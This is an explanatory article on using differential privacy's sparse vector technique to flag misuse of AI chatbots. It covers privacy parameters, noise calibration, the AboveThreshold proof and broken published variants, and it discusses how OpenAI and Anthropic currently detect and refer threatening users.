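# Flagging AI misuse through a differentially private threshold: what the sparse vector technique can and cannot guarantee

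## The monitoring problem and the privacy terms it needs

Companies that run AI chatbots search their users' conversations for misuse, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. Nearly all users do nothing of the kind, and they would like the company to learn as little about them as possible. Differential privacy, a mathematical definition introduced in 2006, limits how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one person's data. NIST, the US standards institute, has published guidelines for evaluating claims of differential privacy, and says large technology companies and the US Census Bureau use it. The sparse vector technique, one of the tools of differential privacy, tests a long stream of questions against private data, and most of the privacy loss comes from the few answers that exceed a threshold. It therefore appears well suited to a provider looking for rare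 misuse.

Serious misuse appears to be rare. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) treats the figure with some suspicion because it can count one person several times. OpenAI also reports a little over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), or roughly one for every six million weekly users. Referrals presumably cover only the gravest cases, and lesser misuse must be far more common, but innocent users still greatly outnumber those who misuse the service. A classifier that wrongly flagged one innocent account in ten thousand would send about 120,000 innocent accounts to reviewers every week. Providers are aware of the tension between detecting misuse and protecting privacy. In August 2026 OpenAI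 introduced Private Safety Processing, which The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) describes as a way to do both.

A gate that responds only when a result is noteworthy seems to solve this problem. An analyst asks how many accounts enquired about topic X this week and gets an answer only if the number is large. For most topics in most weeks, nobody learns anything.

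A plain threshold does not provide this. Suppose a rule raises an alert when at least 40 accounts ask about a given topic. Someone who knows that exactly 39 other accounts asked can tell whether account A did too by seeing whether the alert is raised. Counting over large groups does not solve the problem either. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), the standard textbook, gives the example of asking a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait and how many people not named X have it. Subtracting one answer from the other reveals whether X has the trait. Removing names also does little to help. Researchers re-identified Netflix subscribers in a supposedly anonymous release by matching their film ratings with public ones on another site.

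Any useful rule that works without randomness has the same defect, because it can expose a single record. Such a rule must give different outputs for at least two datasets. If we turn one of these datasets into the other by changing one record at a time, at least one of those changes must alter the output. An observer who knows all the other records can then use the output to distinguish that record's old value from its new one.

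### The definition and what ε measures

Differential privacy therefore applies to randomised algorithms. It compares neighbouring datasets, meaning two datasets that differ in one protected unit, which here will usually be all the data of one account. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

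The probabilities come from the algorithm's coin flips, not from assumptions about how users behave. When δ is zero, adding or removing one account can neither raise nor lower the probability of any output by more than a factor of e^ε, because D and D′ can be swapped in the definition. The absence of an alert is also an output, so the limit covers what an observer might infer from it.

Suppose an analyst who sees the outputs, but not the conversations, wonders whether account A asked about X. By Bayes' rule the odds after seeing an output equal the odds before, multiplied by a ratio: the probability of that output if A asked, over its probability if A did not. The definition caps this ratio at e^ε, and so

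odds after ≤ e^ε × odds before.

The cap translates into the following highest possible suspicions.

| Suspicion before | After, ε = 0.1 | After, ε = 1 | After, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23.2% | 94.3% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.3% |

With ε at 0.1, the analyst learns almost nothing about A. With ε at 1, a vague suspicion stays vague. In the right-hand column, however, suspicion jumps from 10% to 94%, which Ted uses in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* to warn against large values of ε.

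These are upper bounds. An output can also lower the analyst's suspicion, and how often the odds move by the full factor of e^ε depends on the algorithm. Choosing ε remains hard. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) still describes the parameter as lacking a direct and intuitive interpretation in terms of risk, twenty years after the definition appeared. Dwork and Roth regard small values as much alike, so they see no cause for alarm if a system misses a small target of ε and achieves 2ε. A designer can learn very little from a large ε, because the actual leak could be trivial or could be the whole database.

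The odds inequality holds for an observer who already knows everything in the dataset except A's part. For observers who know less, *Prior-itizing Privacy* (2023) cites a result that the bound on the odds is equivalent to differential privacy exactly when different individuals' records are independent. Misuse often violates this independence. In a campaign, which is misuse that shows as a pattern across many accounts, one operator may run forty accounts from one script, so evidence about thirty-nine of them is also evidence about the fortieth.

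The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for failure. *The privacy loss random variable* explains that δ adds up the outputs that break the e^ε limit, each weighted by how badly it breaks it. People often describe δ less exactly as the probability that something goes wrong. An algorithm that picks one of n accounts at random and prints its entire history satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, although it completely destroys one user's privacy every time it runs. Dwork and Roth therefore call values around 1/n very dangerous. For a service with a billion accounts, δ must be far below one in a billion.

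### Facts about the population

Differential privacy limits how much an output can reveal as a result of including one unit's data. It does not stop an observer from learning facts about the population and applying them to a person. A standard example is a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that Mr. S smokes now thinks he is more likely to get cancer and may charge him more, but the study would have found the same thing without his data.

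This kind of inference is more troubling in misuse monitoring. Suppose private counts show that most accounts asking for a certain toxin recipe also use a particular browser extension. An investigator who knows that Alice uses the extension will suspect her, even if she has never asked about toxins. This does not violate differential privacy, because the pattern would have been just as clear without her account.

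This distinction has caused disputes. A 2021 working paper on the US census found that analysts could predict voters' ethnicity from name and address about as accurately with differentially private census data as with the older release, and took this as a sign of weak protection. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, answered that the predictor had learned a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, which is what a census is for, and nothing about any particular respondent. They are right about the definition, but such inferences can still harm Alice, and Dwork and Roth concede that the guarantee does not promise freedom from harm.

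If an observer still has things to learn about the population, the test should therefore compare the conclusions they would draw with and without the person's data, rather than their beliefs before and after seeing the output. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) shows that, whatever the observer knew beforehand, the probabilities they would assign to any event in these two cases differ by at most e^ε − 1. This bound is about 0.105 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1 it is 1.72, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so this version of the guarantee is meaningful only for small ε.

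### The protected unit

Everything above depends on the unit of privacy, which is what one change to the dataset covers. The unit could be a message, a conversation, an account or a person, and the same ε gives very different protection in each case. In Dwork and Roth's example of film ratings, event-level protection hides whether someone watched one particular film, but not a lasting enthusiasm for westerns. User-level protection covers the whole viewing history. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) mentions a system whose unit is whether a user made a trip in a given week.

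An algorithm that is ε-differentially private for one unit is kε-differentially private for any k units together, so the guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the group. If a provider advertises ε = 0.1 per message, a user who sends 50 messages about a sensitive matter has a guarantee of only ε = 5 for the matter as a whole (the right-hand column of the table). Similarly, if the guarantee is ε = 1 per account, a person with three accounts has a guarantee of only ε = 3, and the odds can change by a factor of 20 instead of 2.7.

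The privacy guarantee also depends on what it means to change a unit. Under the add-or-remove convention, neighbouring datasets differ by the presence of one account. Under the replace-one convention, they have the same number of accounts but differ in one account's contents. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* points out that replace-one, oddly, would let a provider publish the exact number of accounts whatever its ε. The calculations below use add-or-remove.

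### Noise for a single count

To hide one account's effect on a number, the algorithm must blur the number by at least as much as one account can change it. The sensitivity of a query, written Δ, is the largest such change between any two neighbouring datasets. If the query is how many accounts asked about X this week, then Δ = 1, because each account is counted at most once. If the query is how many messages mentioned X, one busy account could change the answer by hundreds, and Δ has no limit unless the provider sets one.

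The Laplace mechanism computes the true answer and adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and sharply peaked, with density exp(−|y|/b)/2b at y. The mechanism sets the scale b, which is also the average size of the error, to Δ/ε. For one count of accounts with ε = 1, the scale is 1, so the noise is three or more in either direction about 5% of the time, and ten or more about once in 22,000 draws.

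One can check the guarantee by hand. If the true count is 1,000 without account A and 1,001 with it, the densities of any published value z in the two cases have the ratio exp(|z − 1000| − |z − 1001|). The two distances differ by at most 1, so the ratio is at most e, which is e^ε for ε = 1. Ted works through the same two candidate counts, but with ε = ln 3 (about 1.1) and a true count of 1,000. A published value of 999 triples the observer's odds in favour of the truth, a value of 1,000.5 leaves them unchanged, and a value of 1,003 divides them by three.

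The noise does not grow with the number of users, and this is why the method suits large services so well. An error of one or two is nothing in a count of 1,000, and it is quite enough to hide whether A is in it. (Real software needs more care than the formula suggests. Dwork and Roth warn that rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can make some outputs possible on one dataset and impossible on its neighbour, which ruins the guarantee.)

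### A thousand counts on one budget

Providers want more than one count. When several differentially private algorithms run on the same data, their ε values add up, a rule called sequential composition. Each algorithm draws its own independent noise, so the probability of a combined output is a product, and the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ multiply to e^(ε₁+ε₂). Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because if the same question is answered repeatedly with fresh noise, the average of the answers approaches the true value. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, use this rule to explain the term privacy budget. A designer fixes a total ε, and each step that uses the data consumes part of it.

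Processing an answer after its release causes no further privacy loss. This property, called post-processing, follows almost directly from the definition of differential privacy, because any later calculation only sorts the possible outputs into groups, and the inequality already holds for every group. An analyst can round a noisy count, plot it, compare it with last month's or feed it to a model, as long as the later step does not use the raw data again. Opening the conversations behind a count does use the raw data, so this property does not cover it.

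In the obvious design, the provider draws up 1,000 topics of concern, publishes a noisy count for each one every week, and allows a total ε of 1 for the week. Each count gets ε = 1/1,000, so its noise has scale 1,000. This much noise makes the counts useless for detecting misuse. In a week when nobody asked about any of the topics, about 184 of them would show more than 1,000 accounts. To limit false alarms to about one a week, the provider would have to ignore every count below roughly 6,200, and a campaign of 40 accounts would be indistinguishable from noise. If the ε of 1 had to last a year instead of a week, it would be split among 52,000 counts, each with noise of scale 52,000.

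Dwork and Roth prove an advanced composition theorem under which the total privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, if a small δ is allowed. With δ at one in a trillion, the noise scale for 1,000 counts falls from 1,000 to about 240, which is still large enough to hide forty accounts.

The figure of 1,000 is for the worst case, in which one account might appear in every count. If each account fell under exactly one topic, noise of scale 1 would be enough for all the counts. Dwork and Roth show that one could publish the frequency of 10,000 first names among the US population at ε = 1, probably with no error above about 12. But a person using one account may ask about both malware and forged documents in the same week. The provider could reduce the scale to 5 by counting each account under at most five topics a week, but it would then miss the other topics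 of accounts that covered more than five. The five-topic limit would also reset each week without resetting the privacy budget. A fixed list of topics also doesn't suit analysts who think of new questions as new abuses appear.

In this design, if 995 of the 1,000 topics are quiet, the provider uses 99.5% of its privacy budget on very imprecise counts that nobody wants. AboveThreshold, the algorithm underlying the sparse vector technique, reports only whether a noisy count passes a noisy threshold. In *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited*, Kaplan, Mansour and Stemmer (2020) describe queries that stay below the threshold as essentially free, and in the accounting of Lyu and colleagues they use none of the budget, however many there are.

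## What providers flag today and who reads it

A provider that wants to put AboveThreshold in front of its misuse flags must first decide what the flags are for. A flag may have to find one dangerous person, such as a user planning a shooting, or a campaign, such as a ring of accounts producing spam. Differential privacy affects these two jobs very differently because it limits how much an output can change when one account is added or removed. Removing a lone user's account removes all the evidence about that user, while a campaign of forty accounts would look much the same with thirty-nine. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, currently look for both, and in both cases people end up reading conversations.

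### Flags on one person

In June 2025, a ChatGPT user in Canada described scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's minister for AI that the company's automated system detected the account and human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether to tell the police. The Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged senior management to contact the Canadian police. Management decided against it, and OpenAI only banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the same user, by then 18, allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself. Bloomberg Law's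 *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) attributes those figures to the police.

Detection worked in this case. Software picked out one account among hundreds of millions, and people read what the user had written. OpenAI did not tell the police because its rule for referrals required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes the same arrangement from an earlier company post, in which reviewers could report someone to law enforcement if they judged that the person posed an imminent threat to others.

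OpenAI has since loosened the rule. O'Leary writes that experts in mental health and behaviour now help to assess difficult cases, and that the criteria allow for users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack but may still pose a risk of imminent violence. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. The change probably brings more dangerous people to police attention, but it also leaves more to the reviewer's judgement. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mentions that people also bring up violence in ChatGPT when they ask about the news or for fictional, historical and political purposes. Reviewers who can no longer wait for a named target have to read more of these conversations to work out which users are planning an attack.

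O'Leary also discloses that the attacker had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system to detect banned users who return, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public. This is a problem for privacy as well as safety, because a provider can't reliably make a person the protected unit if it doesn't know which accounts belong to the same person.

The letter promises periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems for detecting violence. These thresholds presumably set how alarming a user's messages must look before a reviewer sees them. AboveThreshold's threshold applies instead to a number computed from many accounts, and changing it does not change how sensitive the gate is to what any particular user has written.

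A flag can expose much more than the message that triggered it. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that police in Florida arrested a man in August 2026 after OpenAI's automated system detected a plan to murder his ex-girlfriend and the company reported it to the FBI. In what appears to be the same case, The Daily Wire reports that OpenAI gave federal agents two months of the man's chat logs, which the agents passed to the county sheriff's office. A deputy who read the logs said they showed a pattern of rehearsal and planning, not vague outbursts. A single message could hardly have shown such a pattern, so there was a good reason to hand over the history. But this means that company reviewers, federal agents and local police may read months of a flagged user's chats.

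Anthropic made a similar referral in September 2026, but less information about it is public. A woman in Florida allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had got a new gun. Deputies arrested her at home. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) traces the first news of the arrest to a local broadcaster on 30 September. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, found in court records a felony charge dated the same day for a written or electronic threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism.

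Everything known about how Anthropic found her comes from the investigators. They wrote in the arrest report that the platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, that her statements were severe enough to be sent to a human review team, and that this team contacted law enforcement. Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case by early October. Its privacy policy allows it to share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. The company's report on government requests uses a narrower standard for emergency disclosures, danger of death or serious physical injury, as Tom's Hardware points out in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

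The woman later said that she used AI like a diary, which could also matter in court. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) explains that the Florida statute covers threats made in a manner in which another person may view them. A diary would not normally qualify, but a conversation that a company's reviewers can open might. It would be odd if the monitoring that exposed the threat also helped make it a crime.

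It is hard to tell how often any of this happens. Anthropic's report on government requests does not count the referrals the company makes on its own initiative. OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, after it loosened its rule, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, observes that the company gave no earlier number for comparison. Regular reports are due from early 2027. Reports about child exploitation are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such material, in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. In the same six months, governments made 28 emergency requests for user data, which start with the authorities rather than with a flag.

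The number of referrals will probably rise. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over claims that it could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and a company facing such a lawsuit risks more by missing a threat than by making an unnecessary report.

### How Clio finds patterns across accounts

Providers also remove whole groups of accounts. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI announced bans on several such groups. Some ran romance scams, some had ties to Chinese law enforcement, and others tried to sway public opinion, for example by discrediting the Japanese prime minister. Anthropic has published a much fuller description of how it looks for such groups. Its paper *Clio* (2024) introduced a tool that sorts very large numbers of conversations by topic. Anthropic has called the tool Anthropic Insights since August 2026, and has let three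 outside research groups design studies with it.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, the accompanying research paper, set out the steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and writes a short summary, typically of what the user wants, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together.
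3. A standard algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into clusters, often thousands of them, by assigning each one to the nearest of k centres.
4. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description for it.
5. Claude groups the clusters under broader headings, and analysts browse the result as a map or a tree.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks why their crew in a Roblox game wants to play ranked matches only when the top crews are online. The question goes into a cluster about competitive gaming strategies, and an analyst sees only the cluster. In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

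To test Clio's accuracy, the Clio team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics and checked whether Clio put them under the right one of 20 headings. It did so 94% of the time, while guessing would have been right 5% of the time. On a second artificial set about harmful subjects, such as drug manufacturing, accuracy fell to 84%. The paper attributes part of the drop to the model's evasiveness about them and to the lower quality of the test conversations. The 84% figure is still the more relevant one for misuse.

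For research on ordinary usage, Clio protects users in four ways. Its conversation summaries and cluster descriptions both omit private details. Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. In a trial on 5,000 conversations, a language model acting as an auditor found identifying information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor had correctly judged 98% of a set of difficult test cases.

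This is good evidence that analysts won't read names or employers in the descriptions, but differential privacy requires that the output would have been about equally likely without any given account. Clio's minimum cluster sizes don't guarantee this because they are thresholds without noise. The appearance of a cluster can reveal one account to an analyst who knows of all the others, and the analyst could have created those others. The attack would take some effort and require access to the results, so the practical risk is probably small as long as few people can see them.

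Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are difficult to apply to Clio because it produces rich textual descriptions. This objection does not apply to a gate that gives only a yes or no to a question fixed in advance, because the gate produces no descriptions. But the gate cannot find topics nobody thought to ask about, which is Clio's main advantage. Anthropic used Clio to look for such topics when it launched a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections. For the elections, Claude first selected conversations about US politics and voting, and Clio then clustered them. Staff reviewed the clusters, looked more closely at a few, and removed some accounts, mostly for ordinary campaigning tasks that Anthropic's rules forbid.

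### What changes when Clio looks for misuse

For safety work, Anthropic switches off two of the four protections (the minimum cluster sizes and the final check of the descriptions), and staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. A minimum size could hide a small ring of abusers, and finding a ring is of little use without learning which accounts belong to it. Restricted access is the main protection for users here. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results, and designated members of the Trust and Safety team read the conversations behind a suspicious cluster. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically on the basis of a cluster. The system excludes some customers, including trusted organisations whose agreements forbid Anthropic to retain their data. For everyone else, the protection depends on the company following its own rules, and users cannot check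 that it does.

The paper describes three cases of abuse found through Clio. In the first, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic removed it. In the second, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic does not generally ban an account for one such violation, but it removed these because they were coordinated. In the third, the owners of several high-traffic accounts turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

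The spam and role-play cases suit a private threshold well because the evidence was many accounts doing the same thing, and removing one account would barely change the count. An analyst would still have to think of the right question and then open the accounts to confirm the abuse.

The resellers are harder to flag because "several" accounts would never reach a threshold of 40, however busy they were. The provider could count conversations instead, but to keep the noise small it would have to cap how many each account can contribute, and the cap would remove the excess traffic that made the resellers conspicuous. Under differential privacy, a scheme run from a few very active accounts is closer to a lone offender than to a campaign.

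Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse. Removing the minimum cluster sizes would not fix this, because k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, however poorly it fits. Clio would probably have grouped the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations with those of crime writers and gamers, under a title that raised no concern. Anthropic has separate classifiers for cases like hers, which examine conversations one at a time.

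## How AboveThreshold and the sparse vector technique work

To catch a campaign like the spam network, a provider would repeatedly ask whether enough accounts have done this to deserve attention. AboveThreshold answers a stream of such questions and stops at the first yes. Dwork, Naor, Reingold, Rothblum and Vadhan introduced the idea in *On the Complexity of Differentially Private Data Release* (2009) as one step in a longer proof. Dwork and Roth's textbook turned it into a stand-alone algorithm, with a privacy proof by Vadhan. Researchers still rely on the textbook version. *Differentially Private All-Pairs Min Cut Values* (2026), for example, uses its theorem in a problem about networks.

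The algorithm takes the private data D, a public threshold T, a privacy budget ε and a stream of queries f₁, f₂, and so on, each with sensitivity at most 1. It then does the following:

1. Draw noise from Lap(2/ε), the Laplace distribution with scale 2/ε, and add it to T. Call the result T̂ and keep it secret.
2. When query fᵢ arrives, compute the true answer fᵢ(D) and add fresh noise from Lap(4/ε).
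3. If the noisy answer is at least T̂, output ⊤ and halt.
4. Otherwise output ⊥ and wait for the next query.

The algorithm draws the threshold noise only once, but draws new noise for every query.

Suppose an analyst asks every week how many accounts requested keywords on a certain topic, with T = 40 and ε = 1. The threshold noise then has scale 2 and the query noise has scale 4. Say the threshold noise comes out at +1.3, so T̂ is 41.3 for the whole run. With some invented counts and noise draws, five weeks might go like this:

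| Week | True count | Noise | Noisy count | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +2.6 | 14.6 | ⊥ |
| 2 | 31 | −5.1 | 25.9 | ⊥ |
| 3 | 43 | −3.8 | 39.2 | ⊥ |
| 4 | 35 | +0.9 | 35.9 | ⊥ |
| 5 | 58 | −1.7 | 56.3 | ⊤, halt |

The analyst sees only the last column. In week 3 the true count was above 40, but the gate missed it because the noise was negative. Noise of scale 4 is at least 3.8 away from zero about 39% of the time, so errors of this size are common. In week 5 the campaign was large enough that the noise didn't matter.

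For five questions, AboveThreshold is hardly better than publishing noisy counts. With a total privacy budget of 1, each of the five counts would need noise of scale 5, and the analyst would get a number for each question. The advantage of AboveThreshold appears when the stream is long. With 1,000 topics a week for a year, published counts would need noise of scale 52,000, while the query noise in AboveThreshold would still have scale 4, although a longer stream gives more chances for a false alert.

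Each topic can have its own threshold. A provider that wants an alert at 40 accounts for one topic and at 500 for another can subtract each topic's threshold from its count and compare the result with zero.

### From one alert to c alerts

AboveThreshold halts permanently after one alert, so a single run is of little use to a provider. The textbook's solution is to restart it. To allow up to c alerts on a total privacy budget of ε, the provider runs AboveThreshold c times in succession, each with a budget of ε/c and a new noisy threshold. The privacy losses add up to ε, but the smaller budget per run multiplies all the noise by c.

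Lyu and colleagues found that much of the threshold noise is unnecessary. Their version splits the budget into ε₁ for the threshold and ε₂ for the alerts, and runs as follows for queries of sensitivity Δ:

1. Draw ρ from Lap(Δ/ε₁) once and keep it for the whole run.
2. For each query qᵢ, draw νᵢ from Lap(2cΔ/ε₂).
3. Output ⊤ if qᵢ(D) + νᵢ ≥ T + ρ, and ⊥ otherwise.
4. Halt after the c-th ⊤.

With c = 1, Δ = 1 and an equal split of the budget, the version by Lyu and colleagues is exactly AboveThreshold. With c = 10 and ε = 1, its threshold noise has scale 2, whereas the textbook version uses scale 20. The query noise has scale 40 in both versions with this split, so accuracy is much lower when ten alerts are allowed than when one is. *Continual Release of Densest Subgraphs* (2025) uses the version by Lyu and colleagues in its algorithms, and that version is the better starting point for a misuse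 gate.

The sparse vector technique is meant for questions that arrive one at a time. Lyu and colleagues found that another standard tool, the exponential mechanism, would be more accurate if the provider knew all its questions in advance and wanted only the c topics with the highest counts.

### The privacy proof

AboveThreshold can give a thousand answers with no more privacy loss than one, though the reason is not obvious. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings*, say its proof goes beyond the composition theorem, because that theorem alone gives a privacy bound that grows with the number of queries.

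The ⊥ answers use little of the privacy budget because they all share one noisy threshold. Suppose datasets D and D′ differ only in that D′ includes account A, which adds one to every count. On D, with a noisy threshold of 41.3, the gate answers ⊥ a thousand times in a row. If it runs on D′ with the same query noise but a noisy threshold of 42.3, every comparison comes out the same, so a single shift in the threshold hides A's effect on all thousand answers.

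A threshold noise of 2.3 is less likely than one of 1.3, so the shift changes the probability. For noise of scale Δ/ε₁, a shift of Δ changes the probability density by a factor of at most e^ε₁. The probability of a thousand ⊥s therefore differs between D and D′ by a factor of at most e^ε₁, and the same bound holds for a million.

The proof for alerts also relies on the query noise. Suppose the gate answers ⊤ to some query on D. On D′ the threshold is now Δ higher, and in the worst case the query's count is Δ lower, so the query noise has to make up a total of 2Δ. For noise of scale 2cΔ/ε₂, a shift of 2Δ changes the density by a factor of at most e^(ε₂/c). There are at most c alerts, so together they contribute a factor of at most e^ε₂.

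In symbols, let p(z) be the density of the threshold noise at z. Let f_D(z) be the probability that every query with output ⊥ stays below T + z on dataset D, and g_D(z) the probability that every query with output ⊤ reaches T + z. Once z is fixed, the queries depend only on their own independent noise, so the probability of a particular output string a is

Pr[M(D) = a] = ∫ p(z) · f_D(z) · g_D(z) dz.

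The argument above gives three inequalities:

- p(z) ≤ e^ε₁ · p(z + Δ)
- f_D(z) ≤ f_D′(z + Δ)
- g_D(z) ≤ e^ε₂ · g_D′(z + Δ)

Multiplying them and integrating over z shows that Pr[M(D) = a] is at most e^(ε₁+ε₂) · Pr[M(D′) = a]. The same argument works with D and D′ exchanged, so M is differentially private with ε = ε₁ + ε₂.

This also explains why the query noise in AboveThreshold is twice the threshold noise. Wang's lecture slides, *Lecture 4 SVT, Linear Query Release (Part II) and Private Selection*, give a more general rule. The threshold can use any noise that gives ε/2-differential privacy for a query of sensitivity 1, and the alert can use any noise that gives the same guarantee for a query of sensitivity 2. Lyu and colleagues prove that half the query noise is enough for plain counts, because adding an account never lowers one count while raising another, so the worst case for an alert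 cannot arise.

### What silence costs

People often describe the technique as if below-threshold answers used none of the privacy budget. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy*, write that there is no privacy cost when the noisy value is below the noisy threshold. *Differentially private testing for relevant dependencies in high dimensions* (2025) says that queries can be answered without using privacy budget on each comparison. Lyu and colleagues themselves say in their introduction that each ⊥ uses none of the budget.

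Each additional ⊥ adds no privacy loss, but a run that outputs only ⊥ still has some. Lyu and colleagues' proof bounds the loss for such a run at ε₁. Suppose account A raises every count by one in a very long stream. The gate can then finish without an alert only if the threshold noise happened to be large and positive. In that region, raising the threshold by one reduces its probability density by the full factor of e^ε₁. As the stream grows, the ratio of the probability of no alerts without A to the probability with A therefore approaches e^ε₁. With ε₁ = 0.5, an observer's odds on A's absence could rise by a factor of about 1.65 without a single alert.

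When there are no alerts, the privacy loss is a fixed amount for each noisy threshold, so the total depends on how often the provider draws a new one. If the provider keeps one threshold for a year and sees no alerts, the loss is ε₁ = 0.5. If it starts a new run every Monday with the same settings, it draws 52 thresholds. For an account whose data enter every week, the loss over a year without alerts is then 26, even though each weekly run could truthfully be described as having ε = 1.

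### Published versions that fail

The technique looks simple, but people have often got it wrong. Lyu and colleagues compared their own version with five earlier ones and found that four of the five did not give the promised guarantee, despite published proofs.

| Change to the algorithm | Where it appeared | Actual guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the noisy value that passed the test | Lecture notes, 2011 | None for any finite ε |
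| No query noise and no alert limit | Feature selection, 2014 | None for any finite ε |
| Query noise ignores c | Frequent itemset mining, 2014 | (1 + 6c)/4 times the stated ε |
| No alert limit, and query noise ignores c | Synthetic data, 2015 | None for any finite ε |

If AboveThreshold published the noisy count it had already computed, instead of ⊤, an analyst could see roughly how far the count exceeded the threshold, but the privacy proof would no longer hold. The published count must be at least as high as the noisy threshold, so it reveals an upper bound on that threshold, which had to stay secret. The proof for the ⊥ answers relies on shifting the noisy threshold upwards, and the upper bound prevents this.

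A simplified form of the counterexample by Lyu and colleagues shows how bad this can be. Suppose T = 40 and ε = 1. Twenty topics each have 40 accounts without account A and 41 with it. A twenty-first topic, which A never asked about, has 40 either way. If the gate answers ⊥ twenty times and then releases the value 40.0, the noisy threshold was at most 40. The noise on each of the first twenty counts must therefore have been below 0 if A is absent, or below −1 if A is present. In the version from the lecture notes, the query noise has scale 2, so each ⊥ is e^(1/2) times as likely without A as with it. Over twenty answers, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, while the promised limit was 2.7. The factor grows without limit as the number of ⊥ answers increases.

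The remedy is to release a count with fresh, independent noise and pay for it from a separate part of the budget.

A less obvious leak of the same kind can occur when the provider forecasts each count from past answers and wants an alert if the true count is far from the forecast in either direction. The provider might compare |forecast − count + noise| with the noisy threshold, as two early papers did. This quantity is never negative, so anyone who sees ⊥ learns that the noisy threshold is above zero. Adding the noise after taking the absolute value avoids the problem.

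Without query noise, the proof still works if every output is ⊥, because shifting the noisy threshold is enough to offset the change in query answers between neighboring datasets. This is probably why the feature-selection version left the query noise out. The proof fails when the output contains both ⊥ and ⊤, as an example with two queries shows.

Suppose the threshold is 40, and the two counts are 40 and 41 on D but 41 and 40 on the neighbouring dataset D′. On D, the output is ⊥ followed by ⊤ when the noisy threshold is above 40 and at most 41, which has a probability of about 20% for threshold noise of scale 2. On D′, the same output would require the noisy threshold to be above 41 for the first answer and at most 40 for the second, which is impossible. Its probability on D′ is therefore zero, so no finite ε can bound the ratio of the two probabilities.

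The counterexample also works with plain counts, even though adding an account cannot lower a plain count the way it lowers the second query's answer here. If the counts are 40 and 41 without account A, and 41 and 41 with it, then ⊥ followed by ⊤ is still possible only without A. An analyst who knows the other accounts and sees this output can be certain that A did not ask about the first topic.

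A newer version of the algorithm adds no noise to the threshold. *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (2025) uses it because testing each query separately with ordinary Laplace noise makes the accuracy much easier to analyse. This version has its own privacy analysis. If the threshold noise were simply deleted from the textbook algorithm, the privacy proof could no longer shift that noise to cover the below-threshold answers, and their privacy losses would accumulate again.

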